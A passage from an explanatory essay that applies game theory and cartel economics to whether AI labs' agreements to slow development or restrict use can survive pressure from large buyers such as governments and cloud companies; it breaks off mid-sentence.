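# Coordinated Restraint Among AI Developers When Large Buyers Control Uptake

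## Who restrains, who buys, and the ideas needed

Coordinated restraint among AI developers is a formal or tacit arrangement in which several companies hold back from something that each could profitably do alone. Here the companies are the frontier labs, the few firms that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Economists study similar agreements in cartels, which are groups of sellers who agree to limit output, raise prices or share out customers instead of competing. A lab may hold back for safety rather than profit, but it still loses business if it keeps the agreement while its rivals break it.

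The other party is the customer. Governments and cloud companies buy AI at scale and pass it on to others, so they have a large say in uptake, meaning which models people end up using. Such a customer has buyer power, which is the ability to change sellers' terms because its orders are large or because it can buy elsewhere. If several labs agree to hold back, will the agreement last when one such customer can give its business to whichever lab does not?

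### Pace restraint and use restraint

The answer depends on whether labs are restraining pace or use. Pace restraint means slowing or temporarily stopping the training of more capable models. Use restraint means selling a model but refusing certain customers or uses. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed pace restraint in September 2026. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about use restraint.

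In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that a company may lose the advantage of being first if it takes its time, and that it loses revenue if it declines to build a lucrative product, such as a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties.

A buyer also sees the two differently. It meets use restraint directly, as a clause in the contract or a request that the model turns down. It knows who refused and what, and it can take the order to another lab. Pace restraint is much harder to see. From outside, a lab that has slowed down on purpose looks like a lab that has fallen behind, and the buyer punishes it without meaning to, simply by choosing the better model. (A finished model that a lab keeps back from release is a mixed case, since buyers may know that it exists.)

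In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that cannot see each other's internal progress until it is deployed. The longer the lag between progress and deployment, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices, and the more tempting it becomes to break an agreement to limit their pace.

### The state and the cloud company

A state deals with the labs in several roles at once, one of which is as a very large customer. Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a policy paper from the Biden years, calls the US federal government the world's largest single purchaser of goods and services, with more than $92 billion spent on information technology in 2021. AI accounts for only part of such spending, but the government can attach conditions to its orders that go well beyond the product. In 1941 President Roosevelt ordered agencies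 to include a ban on racial discrimination in every new defense contract. Later presidents used contracts to require paid sick leave and to fight inflation. This power has limits, and federal appeals courts split over whether the 1949 procurement statute let President Biden require contractors to vaccinate their employees.

A state that buys AI also writes the rules for it and enforces antitrust law, which bars sellers from combining to restrict competition. Sometimes it can also compel firms to sell. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require firms to accept government orders and fill them ahead of others. So a lab that turns down a state may risk more than losing the sale. But the agency that wants a model and the agency that enforces antitrust law may want different things from the lab.

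A cloud company rents out computing power from its data centers. Eyre names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the three that dominate the market. Such a company may buy a lab's models for its own products, resell them to its customers, supply the computing power that the lab trains on, and own shares in the lab. Eyre points to Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's ties with Anthropic. Google has its own frontier lab.

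These interests differ. A reseller can switch to another lab if one withholds something the reseller's customers want. A shareholder loses when its lab loses sales, and a supplier of computing power probably sells less of it if the labs train more slowly. The two kinds of buyer also overlap. When a federal agency gets an AI service through a contractor, the service usually runs on one of the big clouds, so a cloud company's choices can affect what the state is able to buy.

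### Safety as a collective action problem

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, argue that labs can fail to provide safety even when they all prefer it. Suppose that each lab values coming first above coming second. Safety work takes time, money and staff that could have gone into speed, so one lab trims that work and moves up in the race. The others have now slipped, so they trim theirs. The labs end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. In this collective action problem, all would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes it would gain by defecting. For Askell and colleagues, a company cooperates when it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, even if it competes hard on everything else. For restraint in general, defection means breaking a shared restraint to win business or a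 technical lead.

They note that being first is not always an advantage, because a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Where that is so, developers are under much less pressure to race. They also argue that regulation, liability and the market keep drug companies, which value speed too, from racing to the bottom on safety by making unsafe drugs expensive for their sellers. Buyers of AI are a weaker check, because few of them can judge how safe a complex model is.

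### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theorists have two standard models of this kind of problem, and they lead to different advice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two labs each choose whether to hold back or press on. The payoffs below, with Lab A's listed first, come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001).

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
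| **Lab A presses on** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by pressing on and 3 by holding back. If B presses on, A gets 2 by pressing on and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by pressing on whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both press on and get 2, when they could each have had 3 by holding back. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to reach this conclusion. Trust does not help, because a lab that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by pressing on.

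The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A presses on** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here each lab does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual pressing on are both equilibria, outcomes from which neither lab gains by moving alone. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back earns A 4*p* on average and pressing on earns it 3, so A will hold back only if *p* is above three quarters. A lab that thinks the chances are even will press on. With more rivals, a lab needs more confidence in each of them. If restraint fails whenever any lab presses on, and each lab decides independently, a lab with three rivals has to think each is about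 91 percent likely to hold back.

For the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for holding back and 2 + 2*p* for pressing on, so pressing on scores 1 higher whatever *p* is.

The remedy therefore depends on which game the labs are in. Inspections, audits and published data all raise *p*, which may be enough in a stag hunt. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, raising *p* achieves nothing, and somebody has to change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues observe that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse. The five factors that they say favor cooperation correspond to the terms of the sum. One is trust, which is *p*, and the other four are payoffs: a large gain when all cooperate, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting a rival that cooperates, and a heavy loss when everyone defects.

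Labs also meet more than once, which changes the first table. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Skyrms repeats the prisoner's dilemma with a 0.6 chance of another round each time, which works like a discount factor of 0.6. If each lab holds back until the other defects and then presses on permanently, both earn 3 a round, worth 7.5 in total. A lab that presses on from the start against such a partner earns 4 once and 2 a round after that, worth 7, and leaves the partner with a total of 4. If both press on from the start, each gets 5. These payoffs make the repeated game a stag hunt, which it would not be with a discount factor below one half. Repetition therefore makes restraint possible, but each lab still has to believe that the other will hold back.

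A large buyer can undo this. In the stag hunt table, suppose a customer adds an order worth 2 for a lab that presses on alone. That lab now gets 5, more than the 4 from joint restraint, so the labs are back in a prisoner's dilemma even though nothing about the labs themselves has changed.

### Which game the labs are in

A lab that slows down alone does badly in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt tables, so that risk does not show which game the labs are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* relies on it to make the common diagnosis of a prisoner's dilemma. If a lab were sure that the others would hold back, it would hold back too in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers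 verifiably did the same. That answer fits a stag hunt, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to give it.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Its designers chose these classifications and did not derive them from the behavior of firms.

Perhaps neither game fits. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round pays each player 2 if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. Game theorists call this Deadlock, a game in which mutual restraint is worse for both. A dilemma appears only over the whole race, once the payoffs include the risk that unsafe players accumulate. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each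 times the probability of escaping that risk. Mutual restraint is therefore better for both only if the risk exceeds about 13 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar dependence in a theoretical model where a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, both racing and restraint are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. When the danger is high, restraint is the only equilibrium. Which game the labs are in may therefore depend on how dangerous they believe their models to be, and they may disagree about that.

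### Three views of the buyer's part

Many people in the industry hold that a buyer will always find a less restrained seller. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a 2026 petition that, according to Axios, says no lab can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Felstead reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab would change little except who leads. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues formally that when one lab adopts the pace that would suit the whole industry, its rivals slow only part of the way. Even an agreement among all the American labs would not cover outside suppliers, which include foreign labs, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and whatever a large buyer builds for itself.

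Others see the large customer as a possible ally. A buyer that wants safety can make it a condition of the order and let sellers compete to meet that condition. Eyre makes this case for rules that protect competition, and argues that a condition in one contract may become standard across an industry because the firms that lost the bid want to qualify for the next. The same mechanism should work for safety. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a buyer that pays 2 to any lab that holds back raises the payoffs from restraint to 5 and 3, against 4 and 2 for pressing on, so each lab does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. But the buyer has to want safety more than the extra capability, and be able to recognize safety or rely on somebody who can.

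Critics of the labs argue that restraint agreed among sellers is a cartel, whatever the sellers' reasons, and that the law should break it up. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on this ground in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, accept that AI development needs to slow for safety's sake but object that a private pact "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The legal worry extends beyond the labs' critics. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight advises companies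 that a court could treat such an agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation.

Askell and colleagues give a reason to take the critics seriously. A price war is also a collective action problem. The public benefits because the sellers can't agree to end it, though they would all gain if they did. So the fact that labs would be better off cooperating doesn't prove that anyone else should want them to. Supporters of restraint also have to show that the race harms people outside the industry and that the agreement reduces that harm.

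The views about buyers are partly predictions, and each may be right about different customers, or about the same government at different times. The objection that the agreement is a cartel is also about who has the right to decide, so it would still apply even if every developer kept to the agreement.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Game theory can show which conditions make an agreement stable and the direction of a large buyer's influence, but not how strong that influence is in the real market. Gan's model gives precise figures for a race among three labs, but Gan states that they describe a scenario and are not estimates.

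In laboratory markets, people play the role of firms. An experimenter can change one thing, such as the size of the buyer, and see whether agreements break more often. But the experimenter also sets the payoffs, and *Falling Behind* fixed which game its players faced before anyone made a move. Past cartels involved real firms and real money, but the best records tend to come from cartels that authorities caught, which may differ from those they missed. Most past cartels also restricted the supply of an existing product, which is easier to count than research that an AI developer has not done.

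Earlier refusals to sell, particularly to states, are the closest match to use restraint. But there are few of them, and it is hard to know what the buyer would have done had the seller agreed. The events of 2026 are the only direct evidence about frontier labs and their largest customers. They cover only months, and much of the record consists of statements by companies with money at stake and allegations that no court has yet tested.

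## Cartel theory applied to restraint among sellers

An illegal cartel cannot sue a member that cheats, and labs that have only promised one another to hold back are in the same position. Economists therefore ask whether such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that every member earns more by keeping it than by breaking it.

### The critical discount factor

The standard answer for firms that meet repeatedly goes back to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes his strategy as one in which firms keep to the agreed output until they see a sign of cheating, and from then on compete as they would have without an agreement. The labs in Skyrms' repeated prisoner's dilemma followed the same rule, which game theorists call a grim trigger.

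Let *C* be a lab's profit per period when all hold back, *D* the profit of a lab in the period when it defects alone, and *N* each lab's profit when all race. Assume that *D* is larger than *C* and *C* larger than *N*. With a discount factor δ, a lab that keeps to the agreement earns *C* in every period, which is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

A lab that defects earns *D* once and *N* from then on, which is worth

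D + δN / (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. Its numerator is what a lab gains in the period when it defects, and its denominator is that gain plus *C* − *N*, the amount the lab loses in every later period. The critical discount factor rises when defection is more profitable and falls when racing is worse for the lab. For Skyrms' payoffs, the formula gives one half, as before.

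Suppose three labs each earn 30 a period if all hold back. A lab that defects alone earns 70 in that period, after which all three race and earn 10 each per period. The critical discount factor is (70 − 30) / (70 − 10) = 40/60, or about 0.67. If the labs' discount factor is 0.8, holding back is worth 150 and defecting 110, so the agreement can last. If it is 0.5, holding back is worth 60 and defecting 80, so it cannot.

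The threat to race must also be credible, which means that a lab that sees its rivals racing must itself prefer to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is guaranteed only when the risk of disaster is below a certain threshold. When the risk is high enough, a leading firm gains by slowing down temporarily, even if its rival never does. This weakens the threat, although firms that worried about disaster also need it less.

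A "period" in this formula is however long a defector can race before the others respond. Suppose a lab values next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's. The discount factor is then 0.9 if its rivals take one year to respond, 0.73 if they take three, and 0.66 if they take four, which is just under the threshold in the example. Slow detection therefore lowers the discount factor, just as impatience does. In the main version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see each other's progress immediately, so a defector gets no head start. If the threat to race is believable, permanent joint restraint is then possible whenever it leaves each firm at least as well off as mutual racing would.

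### More labs, and the chance that one of them wins

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, lists the number of competitors first among the factors that matter for collusion. The three-lab example shows why, assuming that the industry's total profit stays at 90 a period under restraint and 30 in a race, the labs share it equally, and a lone defector still earns 70.

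| Number of labs | C | N | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 15 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 0.91 |

With more labs, each has a smaller share to lose, while a defector can still take business from all the others if it has the capacity to serve their customers. If a chip shortage limited the defector's profit to 50 instead of 70, the threshold for three labs would be only 0.5.

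The labs may also expect that one of them will eventually win for good, for instance by getting so far ahead that the others can't catch up. If this happens with probability *q* in each period, and the agreement is worth nothing afterwards, a lab should discount next period's profit by a factor of δ(1 − *q*) instead of δ. If δ is 0.9, a 20 percent chance of a final winner lowers this factor to 0.72, still above the 0.67 that the three-lab agreement needs, but a 30 percent chance lowers it to 0.63. The agreement fails once *q* passes about 26 percent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a game with this structure. After the fifth round, the game has a 20 percent chance of ending each time, which the paper treats as a discount factor of 0.8.

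But labs' choices affect when an AI race ends, and a lab that defects also improves its chances of winning. In *Falling Behind*, a player who develops unsafely takes one and a half steps along the track for every step a safe player takes, and the final prize is 100, compared with a prize of 4 in each round. If a defector's head start adds 20 to its expected winnings in the three-lab example, *D* rises to 90 and the critical discount factor rises to 60/80, or 0.75.

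*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about agreements between states, judges an agreement's stability mainly by how much the first to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. The best agreement keeps that gain smallest. A large final prize can therefore lead even fairly patient labs to break an agreement, and threats of punishment in later periods deter them less the nearer they think the finish is.

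### Defection in secret

So far we have assumed that every lab knows when another defects. Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that cartel members cannot count on knowing this. A member that can cut its price secretly earns more than one that sticks to the agreement, so he held that enforcement consists basically of detecting such cuts. Once the others know about a cut, they match it, and the advantage disappears.

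In Stigler's model, cheating on a cartel is safest with a few large customers. If a rival has probability *p* of hearing about any one secret price cut, it has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of hearing about at least one of *n* cuts. When *p* is 1 percent, a seller that secretly cuts its price for 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of getting caught, and one that does so for 1,000 customers is almost certain to get caught.

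For a secret training run, the people who know about it take the place of the customers. If 200 people know and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the probability that at least one does is 0.87. With 50 people, it is about 0.4. These figures assume that people leak independently, but loyalty or fear could keep a whole team quiet. A lab that lets AI systems do more of the work needs fewer people on a run, so it is harder to catch through leaks.

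Cartel members can also look for secret price cuts by watching where customers go, since a cut is pointless unless it attracts them. Stigler calculated how many customers a cheat could attract before its rivals could rule out chance. With ten sellers, 100 buyers and nine buyers in ten normally returning to the same seller, a cheat can raise its sales by about 5 percent at the expense of any one rival, or about 50 percent in all. If the nine rivals pool their information, the limit on the total gain falls to about 29 percent. He added that pooling has a weakness, because one of the firms in the pool may be the cheat.

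A lab's secret training run doesn't take customers from rivals until release, and by then the lab has its lead. When Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before deployment to their model, joint restraint can last at moderate levels of danger only if the lag is short enough, while at high levels it can last whatever the lag. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so good information makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

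The three-lab example gives an idea of how much detection matters. Suppose the other labs catch a defection with probability *m* in the period when it happens, and otherwise never learn of it. The critical discount factor becomes

(D − C) / [(D − C) + m(C − N)].

With certain detection this is 0.67, as before. With an even chance it is 0.8, and with a one in ten chance 0.95.

Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause together, one six months behind the other. Both keep adding computing power during the pause. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, but two years into the pause it needs less than 6. In Gan's example, the agreement can last only while the other side has about 7 months to respond, and the time available drops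 below that in month 19. The figures are illustrative, but among companies too, a longer pause should let a lab that breaks it catch up faster, unless the agreement also limits the stock of chips.

Stigler noted that a cartel with weak enforcement can either set a price not much above the competitive one, so that members have little reason to cheat, or confine itself to areas where it can police its members. For labs, this suggests modest promises about things that others can see, such as when a model goes on sale or who may buy it. Stigler gave "directions of research" as an example of a matter on which firms would find it hard even to define what to agree on. Capability, unlike price, isn't a single number, so a lab may sincerely believe that a training run its rivals object to was within the agreement.

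### Bad luck that looks like cheating

Labs can also make the opposite mistake of seeing a defection where there was none. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) illustrates the difficulty with a dice game. A player who should lose about 15 rounds in 50 will lose 20 about one time in twelve, even with a fair die. Losing 40 in 100 happens about one time in fifty, and losing 400 in 1,000 practically never happens, so a player who goes on long enough will know whether the die is loaded. Frontier labs release only a few major models a year, so they have far fewer observations to judge from.

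Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) distinguish two settings in which cartel members have trouble detecting cheating. In Stigler's, firms can see how much their rivals sell but not at what price. In Green and Porter's, firms can see the market price but not how much each rival produces, so when the price falls, they can't tell whether a member overproduced or demand was weak.

In Green and Porter's model, firms therefore agree on a trigger price. They restrict output as long as the market price stays above it. When the price falls below the trigger, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely, and in equilibrium the added risk just offsets the gain, so no firm cheats. Price wars still break out when weak demand pushes the price below the trigger.

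The firms in this model carry out the punishment even though they know that nobody has cheated. If they excused a low price because they believed everyone had been honest, overproducing would go unpunished and firms would soon have a reason to do it. The price wars therefore sustain the cartel, though an outsider who saw prices swing between high and low might conclude that it kept collapsing.

An unexpectedly strong model could play the same role among labs that a low price plays in a cartel. Rivals can't see whether the lab ran a forbidden training run, found a better algorithm, or finished work that it began before the agreement. Ignoring every such surprise would teach defectors to pass off their gains as surprises, while responding to every one by racing would let an honest lab's lucky result start a race.

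In the earlier example, three labs with an even chance of catching a defection needed a discount factor of 0.8 to sustain their agreement. If there is also a 10 percent chance per period that the labs see cheating where there is none, and any alarm ends the agreement for good, the required discount factor rises to 0.91. If false alarms occur in about 17 percent of periods, no amount of patience can sustain the agreement. With these payoffs, an alarm has to be more than three times as likely when a lab is cheating as when all are honest. Checks that reduce false alarms therefore deserve as much attention as checks that catch more cheating.

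Firms in Green and Porter's model limit the damage from price wars by making them temporary. Between price wars, they also aim for less than the full monopoly profit, because a less ambitious agreement needs fewer and shorter price wars to enforce it. Labs could similarly agree to a mild slowdown instead of a complete halt.

The model also assumes that the industry is stable over time and that firms know one another's costs and decide only how much to produce. AI labs sell different products in an industry that changes quickly, so they would find it harder than Green and Porter's firms to agree on a trigger.

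### Members and outsiders

Friedman's agreement covers every seller, and one departure ends it. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studies a cartel that covers only part of an industry and continues when a member leaves. The members set the price together, and the outsiders accept it and sell as much as they like. The outsiders therefore always earn more than the members, who must limit output to keep the price up.

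When a member leaves a cartel, the price falls and the leaver must sell at the lower price, so leaving may not raise its profit. Let M(*k*) be a member's profit and O(*k*) an outsider's when the cartel has *k* members. The cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, that is, if O(*k* − 1) ≤ M(*k*). It is externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining, that is, if M(*k* + 1) ≤ O(*k*).

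d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one cartel size that meets both conditions. The demand and cost curves of their worked example give these profits for an industry of five firms, scaled so that each earns 125 without a cartel.

| Members | Profit of a member | Profit of an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126.3 | 127.5 |
| 2 | 130.2 | 135.6 |
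| 3 | 137.4 | 150.9 |
| 4 | 148.8 | 177.2 |
| 5 | 166.7 | – |

If all five sellers join the cartel, each earns 166.7, but any one of them could earn 177.2 by leaving. With four members, each earns 148.8 and could earn 150.9 by leaving. With three, each earns 137.4 and would earn only 135.6 by leaving, so members stay, and neither outsider would gain by becoming the fourth. The stable cartel therefore has three members, each earning about 12 more than without a cartel, compared with about 42 more if all five belonged.

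In this example, a cartel in any industry of four or more firms is stable only if it has three members. With 20 firms, three members can raise the price by only about half a percent. The number depends on the particular curves used and is not a forecast for AI, but the same difficulty arises wherever one firm's exit hardly changes the outcome, because that firm does better by leaving.

The table also gives some reason to doubt the grim trigger, the threat to end the agreement if any member leaves. If one of five members leaves, the other four earn 148.8 by keeping the agreement and only 125 by ending it. They would therefore have good reason not to carry out the threat, and a member who foresees this will be less afraid to leave. Labs that make their promises conditional on full participation face the same problem.

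Economists who study environmental treaties use the same two conditions. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reports that the field's founding papers, by Barrett and by Carraro and Siniscalco in the early 1990s, found that typically only two or three countries join a treaty without further inducements. The others benefit from the cleaner air while the members bear the cost.

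### What outside suppliers leave for the members to withhold

Some outside suppliers will never join, and they limit what the members can withhold. When members refuse a customer, they lose the whole sale, but the customer loses only the difference between the members' model and the best one it can get elsewhere. As outside models improve, the customer loses less from a refusal, while refusing costs the members just as much.

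Outside suppliers also make defection among the members more likely. They win the most business when the members hold back, because the members' products look weakest then, so they reduce *C* more than *D* or *N*. In the three-lab example, if outside suppliers cut each lab's profit under restraint by 10, *C* falls to 20 and the critical discount factor rises to 50/60, or 0.83. If they cut it by 20, restraint is no more profitable than racing, and no discount factor below 1 can sustain restraint.

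Members who restrain their pace have somewhat more room, because outsiders learn from them. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a follower that at first gets about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. How far this applies to real outsiders depends on how much they borrow, and Gan derives the 81 percent from assumptions about the gap instead of measuring it. A leader that only slows down will also lose its lead if it falls below the pace of the follower's own research, unless it reaches the finish first.

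Openness can also support restraint. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its findings about capabilities immediately. Since no lab can then gain a lead, the labs stop racing for one and slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This requires every lab to publish, because a single outsider that releases a strong open-weight model while the rest keep their work secret is just another competitor.

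### Where the analogy fails

Cartel members can raise their prices again after a price war, but a lab that has trained a stronger model still has it when the race is over. This weakens the punishment that the whole argument depends on, because a defector that keeps its lead suffers less from the race that follows. If the defector earns 25 a period in that race instead of 10, the critical discount factor in the three-lab example rises from 0.67 to 40/45, or 0.89. If it earns 30 or more, the threat of a race no longer deters it.

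Temporary breakdowns of restraint, like the price wars in Green and Porter's model, would also do more harm among labs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can pause but can't become less capable, and if the frontier is already ahead of safety, the risk continues during the pause. Labs that raced because of a false alarm would therefore resume restraint at a higher level of danger, at least until safety research caught up. Restraint on use is closer to an ordinary cartel, because a lab that has sold to a customer its rivals refuse can let the contract lapse and rejoin them, though it can't undo what the customer has already done with the model.

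A cartel's members also know they have something to gain. As d'Aspremont and colleagues point out, a cartel can always choose the competitive price, so its members never do worse than under competition. Labs that hold back together have no such assurance. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms earn more when both become equally more capable. Apart from the danger, the firms in their model would therefore rather race together than hold back together, and their only gain from restraint is the chance of averting a disaster.

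Most of the harm from such a disaster, however, would fall on people who own no part of a lab. Fudenberg and Koh leave those losses out of their model but note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took any of them into account. Liability is one way to make firms do so. If it cost each of the three labs 10 in each period when any of them raced, *D* would fall to 60 and *N* to 0, and the critical discount factor would drop from 0.67 to 0.5.

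Without something of this kind, *C*, *D* and *N* measure only what the labs earn. The agreement the labs could most easily sustain is then the one that adds most to their profits, and that agreement might keep prices up without making anyone safer.

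## What a large buyer does to an agreement among sellers

The customers in the three-lab example have so far taken whatever the labs offered. In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that large customers instead meet powerful sellers with power of their own, which he called countervailing power. He expected it to work better against a few sellers than against one, because a strong buyer can then play one seller off against another.

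Later economists tried to explain why sellers with an agreement would let a customer do this to them. *A dynamic theory of countervailing power* (Snyder, 1996) starts with an episode from Scherer and Ross's textbook. In 1955 and 1956, the five producers of the antibiotic tetracycline all charged the Veterans Administration $19.1884 for a bottle of 100 capsules. Its largest order was for 30,000 bottles. In October 1956, the purchasing agency of the armed services asked for 94,000. Two firms bid the usual price, Bristol-Myers bid $18.97, and Lederle bid $11.00.

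Scherer and Ross attribute the collapse to the size of the order. The order was also the agency's first purchase of the drug, so the firms had no settled price with this customer, and that may have contributed too.

### One unusually large order

The reasoning behind the size explanation comes from *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984). Suppose *N* firms charge the same high price and each earns Π. One of them can cheat by cutting its price slightly, taking the whole market and earning about *N*Π, a gain of (*N* − 1)Π. It is then punished by losing all its later profits from the agreement. The gain rises with today's demand because Π does, while the punishment depends on expected future sales, which in this model don't depend on today's demand. Above some level of demand, the gain from cheating is therefore larger than the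 punishment.

The firms anticipate the temptation to cheat in a boom and lower their price by just enough to make cheating unattractive, so nobody cheats. Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that can choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition. Those firms stop cooperating whenever demand is high. They also have less future profit to protect, so they cooperate in fewer periods than firms that can adjust by degrees. Some promises by labs look more like this second case. A lab either lets a customer use its model for a given purpose or refuses, though it can sometimes narrow the definition of what it refuses.

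In the three-lab example (*C* = 30, *D* = 70, *N* = 10), suppose that today's business is *k* times the usual size, that all of today's profits grow in proportion, and that business then returns to normal. Keeping the agreement pays if

kC + δC / (1 − δ) ≥ kD + δN / (1 − δ),

which for these payoffs means δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2*k*. The critical discount factor is 0.67 for a normal period, 0.80 when business doubles and 0.89 when it is four times the usual size. Labs with a discount factor of 0.8 can get through a doubling but not a tripling.

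Snyder (1998) applies the same logic to the arrival of a large buyer. Evidence on ordinary booms is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner cite price wars among railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, when demand was high. But *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* finds little support in manufacturing data for price wars in either booms or recessions. It does find that prices in high-margin industries move against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as Rotemberg and Saloner would predict.

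### A buyer that can wait, or order ahead

In the 1996 model, the buyer creates the boom itself. It needs one unit of a good, worth *v*, each period, and can either buy at once or let its needs pile up and invite bids for the whole backlog. Each period of delay reduces the value of an unfilled need to a fraction θ of what it was. The sellers bid in secret, and the buyer takes the lowest bid and announces it.

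Suppose the sellers try to charge the full *v*. The buyer then gains nothing by purchasing, so it loses nothing by waiting. A very long backlog is worth *v*(1 + θ + θ² + …), or *v* / (1 − θ). A seller that undercuts the others gets almost all of this, once. A seller that sticks to the agreement gets a 1/*N* share of it and of all later business. Comparing the two, Snyder finds that the sellers can take everything only if

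δ ≥ (N − 1) / (N − θ).

For three sellers, the threshold is 0.67 if unfilled needs lose all their value at once (θ = 0), 0.80 if they lose half each period, and 0.95 if they lose a tenth each period. In equilibrium, the buyer never waits. Sellers patient enough to collude but below this threshold charge less than *v* so that the buyer keeps purchasing every period. With two sellers, a buyer that loses little enough by waiting will keep at least a fifth of the value, however patient the sellers are.

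The effect is weaker when the sellers have other customers. With three sellers and θ = 0.75, the threshold is 0.89 for a single buyer, 0.80 if the largest buyer accounts for half the market, and 0.67 if it accounts for a quarter. In the last case, the buyer's ability to wait makes no difference. The larger a buyer is, the lower the price the sellers have to offer it. When two buyers merge or purchase jointly, every buyer pays less, because the sellers earn less in total and have less to lose from a price war. When one buyer grows and the rest stay the same size, the others pay more. So a government that pools its agencies' orders weakens an agreement among sellers, but one that brings new spending into the market lets the sellers charge other buyers more.

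Snyder adds in a footnote that a coalition of buyers is itself unstable unless its members share the gains, because each would rather have another member wait.

In an agreement on use restraint, labs coordinate on the terms of sale instead of the price. Labs that behaved like Snyder's sellers would keep refusing small customers but relax the same refusal for the largest one. That would be strange if the purpose was safety, because the largest customers can probably do the most with the model.

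How well a state can wait depends on how it sees its situation. A defense ministry that thinks it is in an arms race has a low θ, so its orders are large but it can't credibly let them pile up. It can order ahead instead, and Snyder reports that long-term contracts give similar results under certain assumptions.

Suppose that all customers in the three-lab example place their orders together, once every four periods, and that each award covers all four. Assume too that payoffs are four times as large as for a single period, that the labs share each award equally (or each have an equal chance of it) under the agreement, that a defector has the capacity to serve everyone it wins, and that nobody can reopen an award before the next round. The labs now compete once every four periods, so the weight they give to the next round is δ⁴ instead of δ. The ratio of the payoffs hasn't changed, so the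 agreement holds if

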